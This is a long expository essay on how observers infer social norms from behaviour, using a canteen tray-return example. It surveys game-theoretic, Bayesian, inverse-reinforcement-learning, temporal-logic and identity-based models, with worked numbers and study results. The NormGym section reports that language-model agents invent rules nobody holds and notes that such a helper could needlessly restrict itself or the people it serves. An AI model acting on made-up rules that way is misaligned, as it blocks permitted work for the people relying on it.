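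This result raises the same question as the trays. A follower that wants only the food also has reason to stay close, because it gets nothing if it arrives alone. Zhang and colleagues modelled the reward as a sum of terms that depend only on each animal's position and the distance between the animals, so an apparent preference for company may partly reflect a sound strategy for getting food. Modelling the other agent doesn't separate these explanations if the model has no term for the agents' joint goal.

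### One set of payoffs, several equilibria

Critics of the strategic view point out that a game can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose returning a tray lowers a diner's payoff by 2, and being reproached by the whole room lowers it by 3, but only diners who return their own trays reproach those who don't. If everyone else returns trays, a diner loses 3 by leaving one and 2 by returning it, so nobody gains by leaving. If nobody else returns trays, a diner loses nothing by leaving one, so nobody gains by returning. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria under the same payoffs. Similarly, permanent defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium at every δ, including those where cooperation is one too. The folk theorem generalises this: if players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play that leaves each of them better off than they could guarantee on their own can be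 an equilibrium.

This is a bigger problem for forecasts than for inference. An observer in the tidy canteen only has to find the payoffs that make each diner's behaviour a good reply to what the others there are doing. Goktas and colleagues show that inference can even be the easier problem, because the payoffs that fit an observed equilibrium can form a convex set (any average of two solutions is also a solution) even when the game's equilibria do not. But someone opening a new canteen needs to know which pattern will take hold, and can't work that out from the payoffs alone.

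Pooling records from both canteens causes problems even for inference with a method that assumes a single equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a game in which two agents could each collect private gems worth 1 or go together to a purple gem worth 6. Half the demonstrations were fully cooperative and half fully competitive, and purple gems made up 50% of the gems collected in them. Agents trained by MA-AIRL never collected a purple gem. The share was 45% with MA-UITD and 51% with a third method, MAMQL. However, MAMQL's inferred rewards correlated at only 0.14 with the true ones, compared with 0.71 for MA-UITD.

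The observer must also choose which kind of equilibrium to assume. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, defined five versions of the inverse problem, each with its own assumption about how two players settle on their strategies. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) still describes this choice as a central challenge and treats the approach of Waugh and colleagues as a principled baseline. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) more cautiously estimates the whole set of payoffs that fit the observed behavior.

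### When people miss the equilibrium

People may not be in any equilibrium, because they misjudge each other and newcomers don't yet know the local custom. Defenders of inverse game theory reply that the players only need to be close to one. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) minimise the total that players could gain by each changing only their own action, averaged over many imperfect observations. Goktas and colleagues use the same total. An older approach requires the slope of each player's payoff to fit the observed choice, and small errors in the data can make its estimates badly wrong. Feik and colleagues simulated 20 firms selling in seven markets, and report that their estimates stayed accurate under noise that made the older approach fail.

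Their guarantee that a small loss means good predictions relies on a condition that rules out multiple equilibria, so it wouldn't cover a canteen that could be either tidy or messy. Tolerance for scattered errors also doesn't help with an error that everyone shares. Suppose all the diners greatly overrate the risk of a scolding, which is really 2% in the full room. An observer who counts scoldings correctly and assumes a quantal response equilibrium still needs S to be 3.39. The observer therefore mistakes the diners' false belief for an extreme dread of criticism, inferring that a scolding lowers a diner's utility by 169 units when it really lowers it by 10.

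### Who does the punishing

A sanction works only if somebody is willing to impose it. In the prisoner's dilemma, players are willing because the punishment is to defect, and defecting against a defector yields 1 while cooperating yields 0. Scolding a stranger may not benefit the scolder. Suppose the scolder loses 1 unit to awkwardness but permanently stops the offender from abandoning trays, and that an abandoned tray makes each of ten neighbours 0.1 units worse off per lunch. At δ = 0.9, each neighbour's future benefit is 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 0.9 units. The table as a whole gains 9 units from a scolding, but each neighbour gains less than the 1 unit they would lose by delivering it. If they all wait for somebody else to do it, S falls to zero and only 12% of trays are returned, all through random error.

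Diners can sanction someone without any effort by not saving them a seat, and if 0.25 units of coolness per lunch is enough to explain the gap, nobody has to make a scene. Diners might also punish anyone who fails to punish. In a game with no fixed end, this need not lead to an infinite regress, because everyone can follow the single rule of being cold to whoever last broke the pattern, whether by leaving a tray or by being friendly to someone who did. The rule requires people to notice who was friendly to whom, which is plausible in an office of thirty but much less so in a motorway service station.

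Or some people may simply want to punish. That would keep the sanctions going, but the strategic view would then depend on a motive it was supposed to do without. The neighbour who scolds now raises the same puzzle that the diner did. An observer who applies the plain model sees the neighbour give up 1 unit to get back 0.9, and has to infer a mistake or an odd taste for scolding.

### When nobody is there to object

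This view has the most trouble explaining why people keep a norm that nobody could enforce, as in the empty room. Sanctions alone explain the 30% return rate only if leaving a tray in an empty room carries an 11% chance of a scolding. If the chance is 0.5%, as in the earlier example, a diner who judges the risk correctly will return about 12% of trays.

Defenders can answer that the diner follows a general policy, because checking who is around before every decision takes attention, and a person caught calculating may lose more trust than one who merely forgot. This is a reasonable explanation of good behaviour in a half-empty room or near a door. It is less convincing for someone on the night shift who has eaten alone for months and can easily see that nobody is there. In the empty room, diners return 30 of every 100 trays. Sanctions and random error together account for about 12 of those,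 and explaining the other 18 requires a motive that operates even when nobody else is present.

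## Third view: people follow shared rules alongside their own desires

Sanctions and random error can't account for all the returned trays. Another explanation is that diners believe people are supposed to return them. On this view, diners still want an easy lunch, but they also give weight to a rule, which sometimes outweighs the effort of returning the tray. The rule applies to everyone who eats in the canteen, unlike one diner's personal wish.

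Tastes differ between people, so an observer has to learn them one diner at a time. A shared rule influences many people, so every diner provides evidence about it, and an observer who has learned it can predict what a stranger will do. A helper also needs to know whether a diner is acting on a desire or a rule, because a diner who likes returning trays would be sorry if a colleague took the tray away, while one who is only following a rule would be relieved.

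### One cause behind many diners

Suppose a newcomer to the canteen thinks there is a 20% chance that it has a norm of returning trays. The newcomer assumes that diners return their trays with probability 0.9 if the norm exists and 0.3 if it doesn't. Three diners finish lunch and all return their trays. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a norm is now

0.2 × 0.9³ / (0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.87

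Then a fourth diner leaves a tray behind, and the probability of a norm drops to 0.49. Each return triples the odds of a norm, but an abandoned tray divides them by seven, so one violation undoes most of the effect of three returns.

The newcomer can also learn from how other people react. Suppose neighbours ask the culprit to take the tray back in 20% of cases where there is a norm and 2% where there isn't. If a neighbour does so now, the odds that there is a norm rise tenfold and the probability reaches 91%, which is higher than before the violation.

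The inference depends on the three trays belonging to three different people. Suppose that 30% of diners always return their trays if there is no norm, 90% always do if there is one, and the rest never do. Seeing three diners return their trays still gives an 87% probability that there is a norm. Seeing one diner return a tray on three days gives only 43%, because the first day already shows what that diner will do on the other two.

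But the newcomer can't use this calculation to tell a norm from a taste that all the diners share. If everyone likes returning trays, they might also return 90% of them. Suppose the newcomer gives a shared taste a prior of 5%, leaving 75% for neither. After three returns, the probabilities are 72% for a norm, 18% for a shared taste and 10% for neither. The norm will remain exactly four times as likely as the shared taste, however many more trays the newcomer watches.

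People keep their tastes when they go somewhere new, but norms mostly apply only in particular places, so the newcomer could check whether the same diners still return their trays at a café where staff clear the tables. If a diner asks someone else to take a tray back, that also favours the norm, because people who merely enjoy returning their own trays have no reason to care about anyone else's. The request is weaker evidence against a shared taste for clean tables, because that taste would explain both the returns and the request.

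### How people infer norms

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether people reason this way. They recruited 200 people in the United States online and described two scenes to each. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who has been watching unnoticed, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops some crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches.

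Tan and Ong compared three models of how people might think norms work:

- **Joint effect:** the norm and the person's desires both influence the action, but the norm doesn't change what the person wants.
- **Desire mediation:** the norm influences the action only by changing what the person wants.
- **Fully connected:** the norm changes what the person wants and also influences the action directly.

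Some participants estimated the inputs to these models, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there were a norm but Bailey didn't want to. For each scene, about 50 others judged how likely the norm was, and what each person wanted, given what Bailey and Casey did. Tan and Ong fed the first group's estimates into each model and measured how closely its conclusions correlated with the second group's judgements. They also tried models that left out norms or desires.

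| Model | Returning trays | Not littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The estimates of the ingredients support the fully connected model. Participants thought a norm would make Bailey more likely to want to return the tray, which contradicts the joint effect model. They also thought the norm would make Bailey more likely to return the tray whether or not Bailey wanted to, which contradicts desire mediation.

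The correlations agree for littering but not for trays, where the fully connected model tied with the model without norms for worst of the three. Tan and Ong suggest that participants' ideas about norms may vary too much for averages to reveal which model is right. Their conclusion that accurate inference requires both norms and desires therefore rests mainly on the littering scene.

Participants revised their beliefs in the same directions as the newcomer. They thought a norm less likely if Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey then asked Bailey to return it. However, this is evidence about how people explain behaviour. People could believe that norms influence actions directly and be wrong.

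### Putting norms into a Markov game

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, extended this approach to behaviour over time. In their norm-augmented Markov games, a norm ν is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 otherwise. Each agent has its own reward R, a probability P(ν) that others follow each norm, and a cost C(ν) for breaking it. The agent then plans with an adjusted reward:

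R′ = R − Σ P(ν) C(ν) ν(history)

The sum is over all candidate norms, so the more certain an agent is that a norm exists, the more weight it gives that norm.

For a diner who gets no pleasure from returning trays and has β = 1, the log odds of returning one are P × C − 2. Suppose the diner has seen three returns and is 87% sure of the norm. To match the 80% return rate in the full room, C must be 3.89. In the empty room, the diner can't see what other people do when they eat alone, and may think there is only a 20% chance that the norm covers solitary meals. The model then predicts a return rate of 23%, which is closer to the observed 30% than the 12% that random error alone would produce. If the diner thought there was a 30% chance that the norm covered solitary meals, the prediction would match the observed rate.

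This explains the difference between the rooms only if the observer can check the diners' beliefs, perhaps by asking whether people who eat alone are supposed to return their trays. Without such a check, the observer can adjust P for each room, just as they could adjust a separate taste.

Oldenburg and Tan represent norms as two kinds of rules. A prohibition forbids actions that have a certain effect, such as moving onto a square that contains apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent with the cleaner role must clean it within 20 steps. The tray norm would be an obligation triggered by finishing a meal, with perhaps five minutes to get the tray to the rack. Agents pursue their own rewards while respecting prohibitions, and switch to meeting an obligation when its trigger occurs.

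An agent learns the norms by watching the others and updating its belief in each candidate norm separately. For each one, it calculates how likely the others' actions would be if that norm were the only one in force and they chose with Boltzmann error, then applies Bayes' theorem. It also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain. This assumption may be false, but it saves the agent from having to infer what the others believe.

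In the simulations, agents collected apples that regrew more slowly as a nearby river became polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, which a newcomer had to pick out from 68 candidates. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas Oldenburg and Tan report millions for methods that learn habits from sanctions. The exception was a farmer's obligation to pay a cleaner, which the newcomer gave an average probability of only 0.4. Farmers had to run after their cleaners to pay them, and when they failed, the newcomer often took this as evidence against the obligation. An observer could make the same mistake in a canteen where the rack is often full.

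The newcomer also accepted many norms that nobody held. By the end of the runs with five real norms, it had found 83% of them on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. This implies that it accepted roughly 13 norms, about nine of them false. In runs with a single real norm, it found that norm 57% of the time, and only 6% of the norms it accepted were real, which again implies about nine false ones.

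Some of the false norms came from accidental regularities. Because cleaners kept the river fairly clean, nobody moved while it was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer inferred that moving at those pollution levels was forbidden. Others arose because the newcomer updated its belief in each rule separately. If diners always return their trays and always happen to finish by two o'clock, the rules "return your tray" and "return your tray by two" both gain support, even though the simpler rule is enough to explain their behavior.

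Oldenburg and Tan also replaced agents that "died" with new ones that didn't know the norms. A prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to disappear even when agents lived for 600 steps. Each obligation applied to one role, so a new agent had only one other agent in that role to learn from. In another experiment, three agents with no established norms converged on shared ones by trying out possible rules and learning from each other's attempts. Many of these rules served no purpose, although arbitrary rules can help keep a system of norms stable.

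### Rules that need memory

Obligations are difficult for IRL because whether someone has met one can depend on what happened earlier. Suppose two people are standing at the canteen door with empty hands. One has left a tray among many others on the tables, and the other ate a sandwich from home. The tray rule requires only the first person to turn back. But if the state records only where people are and what they are holding, both are in the same state. A reward that depends only on that state, the action and the next state is the same for both people if they turn back, and the same for both if they walk out, so it can't represent the rule.

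Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, use this kind of argument to propose inferring norms directly as formulas in linear temporal logic. This logic adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G means "always", F "now or later", X "at the next step" and U "until". The tray rule can be written as

G(finished → F returned)

This means that whenever a diner has finished eating, the tray is on the rack then or later. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), an early application of this logic to social norms in Markov decision processes, notes that similar approaches had assumed that the outcomes of actions are certain.

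Kasenberg and colleagues search for short formulas that the observed behaviour violates much less than random behaviour would. They measure a violation by the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted for the rest of the record to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. Comparing the record with random behaviour excludes rules that can't be broken, such as "return your tray or don't", because random behaviour wouldn't violate them either.

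Their main example is a care robot that should help a patient if and only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. The patient gives or withdraws consent only occasionally. In each of 500 trials, they ran IRL on 30 demonstrations by a robot that followed this rule. A robot using the inferred reward did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of time steps in every trial.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the state in this simulation also records whether the robot gave care at the previous step. The robot can therefore follow the rule by repeating its last action until a new signal arrives, and a reward for doing so depends only on the current state and action. Kasenberg and colleagues tested a version of IRL that attached rewards only to the six possible states. Since the robot's actions don't affect the patient's signals, giving care has the same advantage or disadvantage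 in every state under such a reward. Unless the robot is indifferent, its best policy is always to give care or never to give it.

The two people at the door are a better example, because nothing in their recorded state reveals who left a tray. An observer can still represent the rule with a reward by adding to the state whether the person has a tray to return, and penalizing leaving without returning it. More generally, a computer can convert a temporal-logic formula into a small automaton that tracks the relevant history, and ordinary planning works again once the automaton's memory is part of the state.

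Kasenberg and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that an observer who doesn't know the norm doesn't know what to add. If the observer recorded everything, no state would ever occur twice, and recording just 20 yes-or-no facts in case they matter would multiply the number of states by about a million. They accept that other methods could learn a reward and the necessary memory together, which is close to what their own method does. However, searching through formulas is slow, and they expected the search to take a long time on the consent example. They report no result for it there.

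The researchers ran the search on the behaviour of an agent that followed no norm and maximised random rewards on a 4 × 4 grid. In many of the 50 trials, an agent that obeyed the inferred formulas earned nearly as much as the original agent. A rule can therefore predict a person's behaviour well even when the person isn't following any rule.

*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, reduces the computation needed for planning by keeping context separate from the state. In its example of a waiter robot, the state is the robot's location and the context is which guests currently want a drink. Each norm has its own reward over locations, and the robot learns how much weight to give each norm in each context. Putting ten yes-or-no facts about context in the state would make each round of planning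 calculations about a million times larger, whereas keeping those facts separate makes it only 20 times larger if there are 20 norms.

This saving is possible only if the robot's actions don't affect the context. It would not help with the people at the door, since whether they have a tray outstanding depends on what they did earlier.

Temporal logic may also be a poor way to represent real-life norms, as *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) argues using a paradox inspired by them. Difficulties can arise with rules about what to do after breaking another rule. Suppose diners must not leave trays, and anyone who does must apologise to the cleaner. With the violation cost that Kasenberg and colleagues use, deleting the moment when a diner leaves the tray is enough to satisfy both rules. A diner who apologises therefore has the same cost as one who doesn't, although most people would think the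 apology mattered.

### Learning from people who comply

Sanctions provide little information in a group where almost everyone follows the rules. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) instead compares what people do with what they could have done. The observer already knows the plans available to everyone. It identifies a person's goal, lists the other plans that would have achieved that goal and looks for steps that people consistently avoid. If people travelling from Aberdeen to Paris never change in London, even though some routes go that way, there may be a rule against it. Steps that appear in every plan people carry out may be obligatory.

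The basic method rejects a possible norm after a single violation. If 20% of diners leave their trays, it would reject the tray rule after five diners on average. Oren and Meneguzzi also describe an extension that allows for violations.

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention a related approach called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers hidden constraints from the behaviour of experts who obey them. The observer usually knows the reward and looks for constraints that would explain why the experts give some of it up. Suppose walking around a rug takes 1 unit more effort than walking across it. With β = 1 and no constraint, a diner would go around it 27% of the time, so the chance that five diners would all go around is only about 1 in 700. A rule against stepping on the rug would explain their behaviour, but so would a wet rug. An observer who is wrong about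 the reward, for example because they don't know the rug is wet, can therefore infer a rule that doesn't exist.

Exceptions make inference even harder. Alcaraz (2026) notes in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that some circumstances can make a norm irrelevant, further circumstances can bring it back into force, and designers often have to write such norms by hand. For example, a full rack might excuse diners from returning their trays, unless there is another rack around the corner. An observer who doesn't know about the exception will count every excused diner as evidence against the norm.

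Even an observer who knows the norm may not know how much it matters to a particular person. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, studied this with simulated players of the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer demands part of a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the demand. The simulated proposers demand a weighted average of what their values recommend and what they think is normal. They take the normal demand to be halfway between the highest demand they have seen accepted and the lowest they have seen rejected.

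Suppose those demands are 580 and 820 out of 1,000, which puts the norm at 700. A proposer who demands 600 may ignore the norm and have values that recommend 600, or may have values that recommend 500 and give the norm equal weight. An observer can test which is true by playing the responder and rejecting the demand, which lowers the apparent norm to 590. A proposer who ignores the norm will demand 600 again, but one who gives it equal weight will demand 545. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues found that free exploration and "what if" questions both increased confidence in the estimates, but the questions needed fewer interactions.

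### Can language models learn arbitrary norms?

Li and colleagues built NormGym to test whether an AI agent can enter an unfamiliar community and learn its norms. The agent moves around a simplified café, bank or other public place with up to nine others. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community follows one of 50 arbitrary norms, so a language model can't simply rely on customs it learned in training. The norms fall into four groups:

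- **Access** (12 norms), such as leaving only by the left door.
- **Procedure** (11 norms), such as never moving on turns divisible by three.
- **Coordination** (16 norms), such as queuing in a zigzag.
- **Allocation** (11 norms), such as using the door assigned to one's shirt colour.

Agents can break these norms, but each violation immediately marks the offender with a red cross that everyone can see. The newcomer also loses 20 units for each violation, twice the reward for reaching a goal. It spends 200 steps in the café and keeps a written account of what it thinks the norm is. It then enters new test episodes, where it can no longer revise that account. Joint success means reaching both goals without a violation. Li and colleagues designed the tests so that an agent that takes the shortest path and ignores the norm always fails.

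| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human performance for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not working it out. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals in the café, which also shows that the tasks themselves were not the main obstacle.

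Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, and Li and colleagues reported the best human performance for each norm. The human figure therefore reflects the best of about four attempts per norm, not how well a typical person would do. It establishes that people can solve the tasks, but it isn't a fair comparison with the models' averages.

The models learned mostly from their own violations. Seeing another agent break the norm improved their beliefs less, and seeing others comply hardly improved them at all. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without being sanctioned, but the model kept its belief until it received a sanction itself. Since every real violation leads to a sanction, a single one of those moves should have been enough to show that the rule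 didn't exist.

The way Li and colleagues presented the information may explain some of this. They described the newcomer's own sanctions in the text of the prompts, but showed other agents' sanctions as crosses in the picture. The models' memory also covered only the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier ones involving sanctions. But short memory can't fully explain the 173 missed moves, which averaged about 30 every ten steps. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on both that and their own mistakes.

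Li and colleagues also tested whether success came from copying the other agents. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm, though it did worse on two norms that banned a particular door. In one of these cases, it interpreted the pauses as queuing and giving way. A common habit is like the taste that all the diners share, and the model could usually use sanctions to tell it apart from a rule.

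Like Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer, the models also inferred rules that didn't exist. In Claude Opus 5's final accounts, 43% of the rules were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. For example, it might correctly describe the shape of a queue but invent areas that nobody was supposed to enter. A helper that believed in such rules could needlessly restrict itself or the people it serves.

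Avoiding every violation can also keep an agent from reaching its goals. Li and colleagues trained conventional reinforcement learning agents for a million steps on each norm, but the agents achieved joint success in only 8% to 13% of café episodes. They waited on more than half of their steps, probably because standing still safely avoids penalties. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they reached nearly all their goals but rarely followed the norm.

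Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, helped a little. Li and colleagues trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. Joint success rose from zero to 13.7% (seven of 51 episodes) when they trained it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Training on either task alone gave 2.0% or less. The model improved far more on the training exercises, where its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53.4% to 83.6%, but it still barely changed its beliefs after watching other agents.

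### Why break-the-rule costs are more than a taste

The violation cost C and a taste for returning trays predict different behaviour only when beliefs about the rule change. For one diner in one room, a liking of 3.39 and an expected violation cost of 3.39 predict the same behaviour. Suppose the manager puts up a sign saying that staff will clear the tables. Diners who believe it no longer think there is a norm, so their return rate should fall to 12% in both rooms. If they had returned trays because they liked doing so, the sign would not change their return rate.

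The sign would also remove the risk of a reproach, so it can't distinguish a rule from a fear of sanctions. The night shift is a better test. With C = 3.89, a diner who is certain that the rule also covers people eating alone will return 87% of trays, while one who cares only about sanctions will return about 12%.

Oldenburg and Tan's model doesn't explain why a diner would face this penalty when nobody could object. They leave motivation open and note that designers can often make machines want to comply. For the diner on the night shift, the penalty might come from feeling like someone who leaves a mess for others.

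## Fourth view: identity and self-image are part of what people want

The fourth view treats how people feel about themselves as an ordinary part of what they want. People value being a certain kind of person, or at least thinking of themselves as one, and will give up some effort or money for it. On this view, the diner on the night shift is acting on that preference, not making a mistake or guarding against a reproach. The plain model misreads the act because it puts a value on trays and effort but none on what the diner learns about himself or herself from the act.

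### Identity in the utility function

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, wrote the utility of a person j as

Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ)

Here aⱼ is what j does, a₋ⱼ is what everyone else does, and Iⱼ is j's identity, or self-image. Identity depends on all these actions, the social categories j assigns people to, how well j fits the ideal for j's own category, and prescriptions for how people in each category should behave. In the canteen, the category might be "one of the team", and the prescription might be that team members clear up after themselves. A team member who leaves a tray saves some effort but has a lower Iⱼ.

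Akerlof and Kranton avoided the word "norm" because economists often used it for rules that people obey for fear of punishment. Their agents follow prescriptions mostly to maintain their self-image. This explains why breaking a rule makes an agent worse off, which Oldenburg and Tan's model left open. It also changes the forecast, because a contractor may know the tray rule but lose nothing by ignoring it if they don't feel part of the team.

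Other people's actions can also affect identity. In one of Akerlof and Kranton's examples, male coal handlers at a power plant tossed a female colleague back and forth and made as if to push her onto the conveyor belt. On their reading, a woman doing a "man's job" made the men feel less masculine, and they acted to restore that feeling. A milder version of this response could explain who scolds people in the canteen. The neighbour who gave up 1 unit to get back 0.9 seemed irrational, but if an abandoned tray is an affront to the team and speaking up repairs it, an identity gain of just over 0.1 is enough to outweigh the loss.

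The danger is that an observer can explain anything by inventing a suitable category. Aguiar, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2007) complain in *Personal Identity in the Dictator Game* that economists have used "identity" to mean a payoff, a set of categories, an internalised norm and several other things. They add that it is often unclear whether people apply a category to themselves or the researcher applies it to them.

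Their remedy was to ask people for their own prescriptions. Students in Mexico divided a sum of money between themselves and a recipient who had no say, and afterwards stated what division would be fairest. Aguiar and colleagues assumed that each student valued both the money and the match between deed and principle, and calculated the weight w on identity from the two answers. If the sum is 100, the formula is

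w = 1 − kept / (50 + fair share)

A student who thinks 50 is fair but keeps 70 has a weight of 0.3, and one who keeps everything has a weight of 0. The formula gives 0.5 to a student who keeps exactly 50, but under the same utility function anyone with a higher weight would also keep 50. For people who follow their principles, the formula therefore gives only a minimum weight. Asking people for their principle after they have chosen also lets them adjust it to fit what they did. Even so, Aguiar and colleagues found that choices matched principles less well than they expected, and they advise caution in attributing identities to people.

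### Learning who one is from what one does

Another line of work assumes that people are unsure of their own values and infer them from their acts, much as an outsider would. Bodner and Prelec called the resulting motive self-signalling. In *Self-Signaling and Prosocial Behavior*, Dubé, Luo and Fang (2015) describe a person as having two parts, a decider who chooses the act and a judge who draws conclusions from the act without seeing the motive. The person gets ordinary utility from the act's consequences and "ego utility" from the judge's conclusions.

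Bénabou and Tirole developed this in 2006 into a theory of good deeds and money. Paying people for a good deed makes it harder to tell whether they acted from generosity or greed, so payment can make them less motivated to do it. In their 2011 model, people's beliefs about their own values are an asset. People remember what they did but forget why, so they can invest in their future self-image by doing good deeds now.

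Suppose a diner who believes they are considerate is 0.08 units happier each day than one who believes they are not. At δ = 0.9, that belief is worth 0.08 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.8 units. The calculation is similar to the earlier one for colleagues who stay cool towards an offender, but the diner keeps their self-image after leaving the job. The contractor, who had little to fear from colleagues, therefore has as much reason as a permanent employee to return a tray in the empty room, provided both discount the future equally.

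### Why a lone diner is playing a game

Suppose half the diners are caring and get 1.5 units from sparing the cleaner a tray, while the other half are indifferent and get nothing. Returning a tray takes 2 units of effort, so neither type would do it without another motive. Each diner also gets an image payoff, equal to λ times the probability a judge assigns to the diner being caring, given what the diner did. The judge may be the other diners or the same diner later on. We ignore random error for now.

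If only caring diners return trays, returning a tray raises the probability that the diner cares to 1, and leaving it lowers that probability to 0. A caring diner gets 1.5 − 2 + λ for returning a tray and 0 for leaving it, so returning is at least as good as leaving if λ is at least 0.5. An indifferent diner gets λ − 2 for returning it and 0 for leaving it, so leaving is at least as good if λ is at most 2. This behaviour is therefore an equilibrium when λ is between 0.5 and 2.

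If nobody returns trays, leaving one reveals nothing, and the probability stays at one half. Suppose anyone who did return a tray would count as caring. A caring diner would then get λ − 0.5 for returning it and λ/2 for leaving it, so leaving is at least as good as long as λ is at most 1. The same reasoning for higher values completes the picture:

| Image weight λ | Who returns trays |
|---|---|
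| Below 0.5 | Nobody |
| 0.5 to 1 | Caring diners only, or nobody |
| 1 to 2 | Caring diners only |
| 2 to 4 | All caring diners and some indifferent ones |
| Above 4 | Everybody |

At λ = 0.75, diners in one canteen may return half the trays while diners with identical utilities in another return none. An observer using the plain model would infer that only the first canteen has people who like returning trays. In a third equilibrium, half the caring diners return their trays, but this equilibrium is unstable. If slightly more of them return their trays, leaving one looks worse, and the rest start returning theirs too.

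These complications arise because, unlike in an ordinary decision, a caring diner's best choice depends on what an indifferent diner would do. This is true even for someone eating alone, since what an act reveals about a person depends on what they would have done with different values.

Image concerns can also leave both types worse off. At λ = 0.75, a caring diner who returns the tray gets 0.25 units and an indifferent diner who leaves it gets 0, but both would get 0.375 if nobody returned trays. The probabilities average one half whatever the diners do, so improving one type's image worsens the other's, and the effort produces no overall gain except for the cleaner.

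Psychological game theory, which dates from the late 1980s, is the general framework for such cases. It lets payoffs depend on beliefs as well as actions, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, and theorists have used it to model surprise, embarrassment and guilt. *Perception Games and Privacy* (Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2014) studies a related kind of game with a single decision maker and an observer who only forms an opinion. In equilibrium, each type of decision maker chooses the best act given the opinion each act would produce, and the observer forms those opinions from the types' behaviour using Bayes' theorem.

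In their example, Alice leans left or right and chooses between a left-wing and a right-wing blog. Reading the one she agrees with adds 1 to her payoff, and revealing her politics completely subtracts 1. In the three equilibria, Alice reads the blog she agrees with, reads the left-wing one whatever her views, or reads the right-wing one whatever her views. Alice wants to reveal nothing, whereas the diners want to look caring, but the lesson for an observer is the same. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky show that people who care about privacy may still reveal themselves fully when most others don't mind doing so, so open behaviour doesn't prove that someone doesn't mind being seen.

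### Fitting image to the two rooms

Adding random error with β = 1 brings the model closer to the observed diners. With no concern for image, caring diners return 38% of their trays and indifferent ones 12%, or 25% overall. A self-image weight of 0.82 raises the overall rate to the 30% seen in the empty room. In the full room, where other people judge as well, the total weight must be 8.2 to produce 80%. With this much error, each weight leads to only one return rate, so the model no longer has several equilibria.

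Choosing two weights to match two percentages again gives only weak evidence for the model. The 30% rate in the empty room could also be explained without self-image, if caring diners valued returning a tray at 1.92 instead of 1.5. But the model also predicts that someone who returns a tray in the empty room has a 75% chance of being caring, compared with 57% in the full room, where many indifferent diners return theirs too. People who learn of both acts should therefore think better of the diner in the empty room.

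Payments provide another test, because they change what an act reveals. Without random error and with λ = 1.5, only caring diners return trays. If the canteen then pays 0.8 units per tray, a quarter of the indifferent diners start returning theirs, and the chance that someone who returns a tray is caring falls from 100% to 80%. The share of trays returned still rises from 50% to 62.5%. A payment reduces returns only if it makes returning a tray look bad enough to drive away more people than the payment attracts.

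### Image weights from cinema tickets

Dubé and colleagues looked for this reversal among real consumers and then estimated the image weights behind it. Working with a mobile phone company in a large Chinese city, they sent randomly chosen customers a text message offering a cinema ticket. Some offers included a discount, some included a donation to poor elderly people for each ticket sold, and some included both. Customers bought on their own phones, and the price went on their monthly bill, so any improvement in image was mainly in how they saw themselves.

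A first experiment, with 10,500 customers, used mostly small amounts and found no sign that a small discount makes people less likely to buy. The second offered 30,300 customers a ticket for an X-Men film that normally cost 100 RMB (yuan). The table gives the percentage who bought a ticket.

| Discount (RMB) | No donation | 5 RMB donation | 10 RMB donation | 15 RMB donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
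| 0 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 35 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.30 |
| 50 | 5.57 | 4.20 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| 60 | 6.00 | 4.80 | 1.70 | 1.40 |
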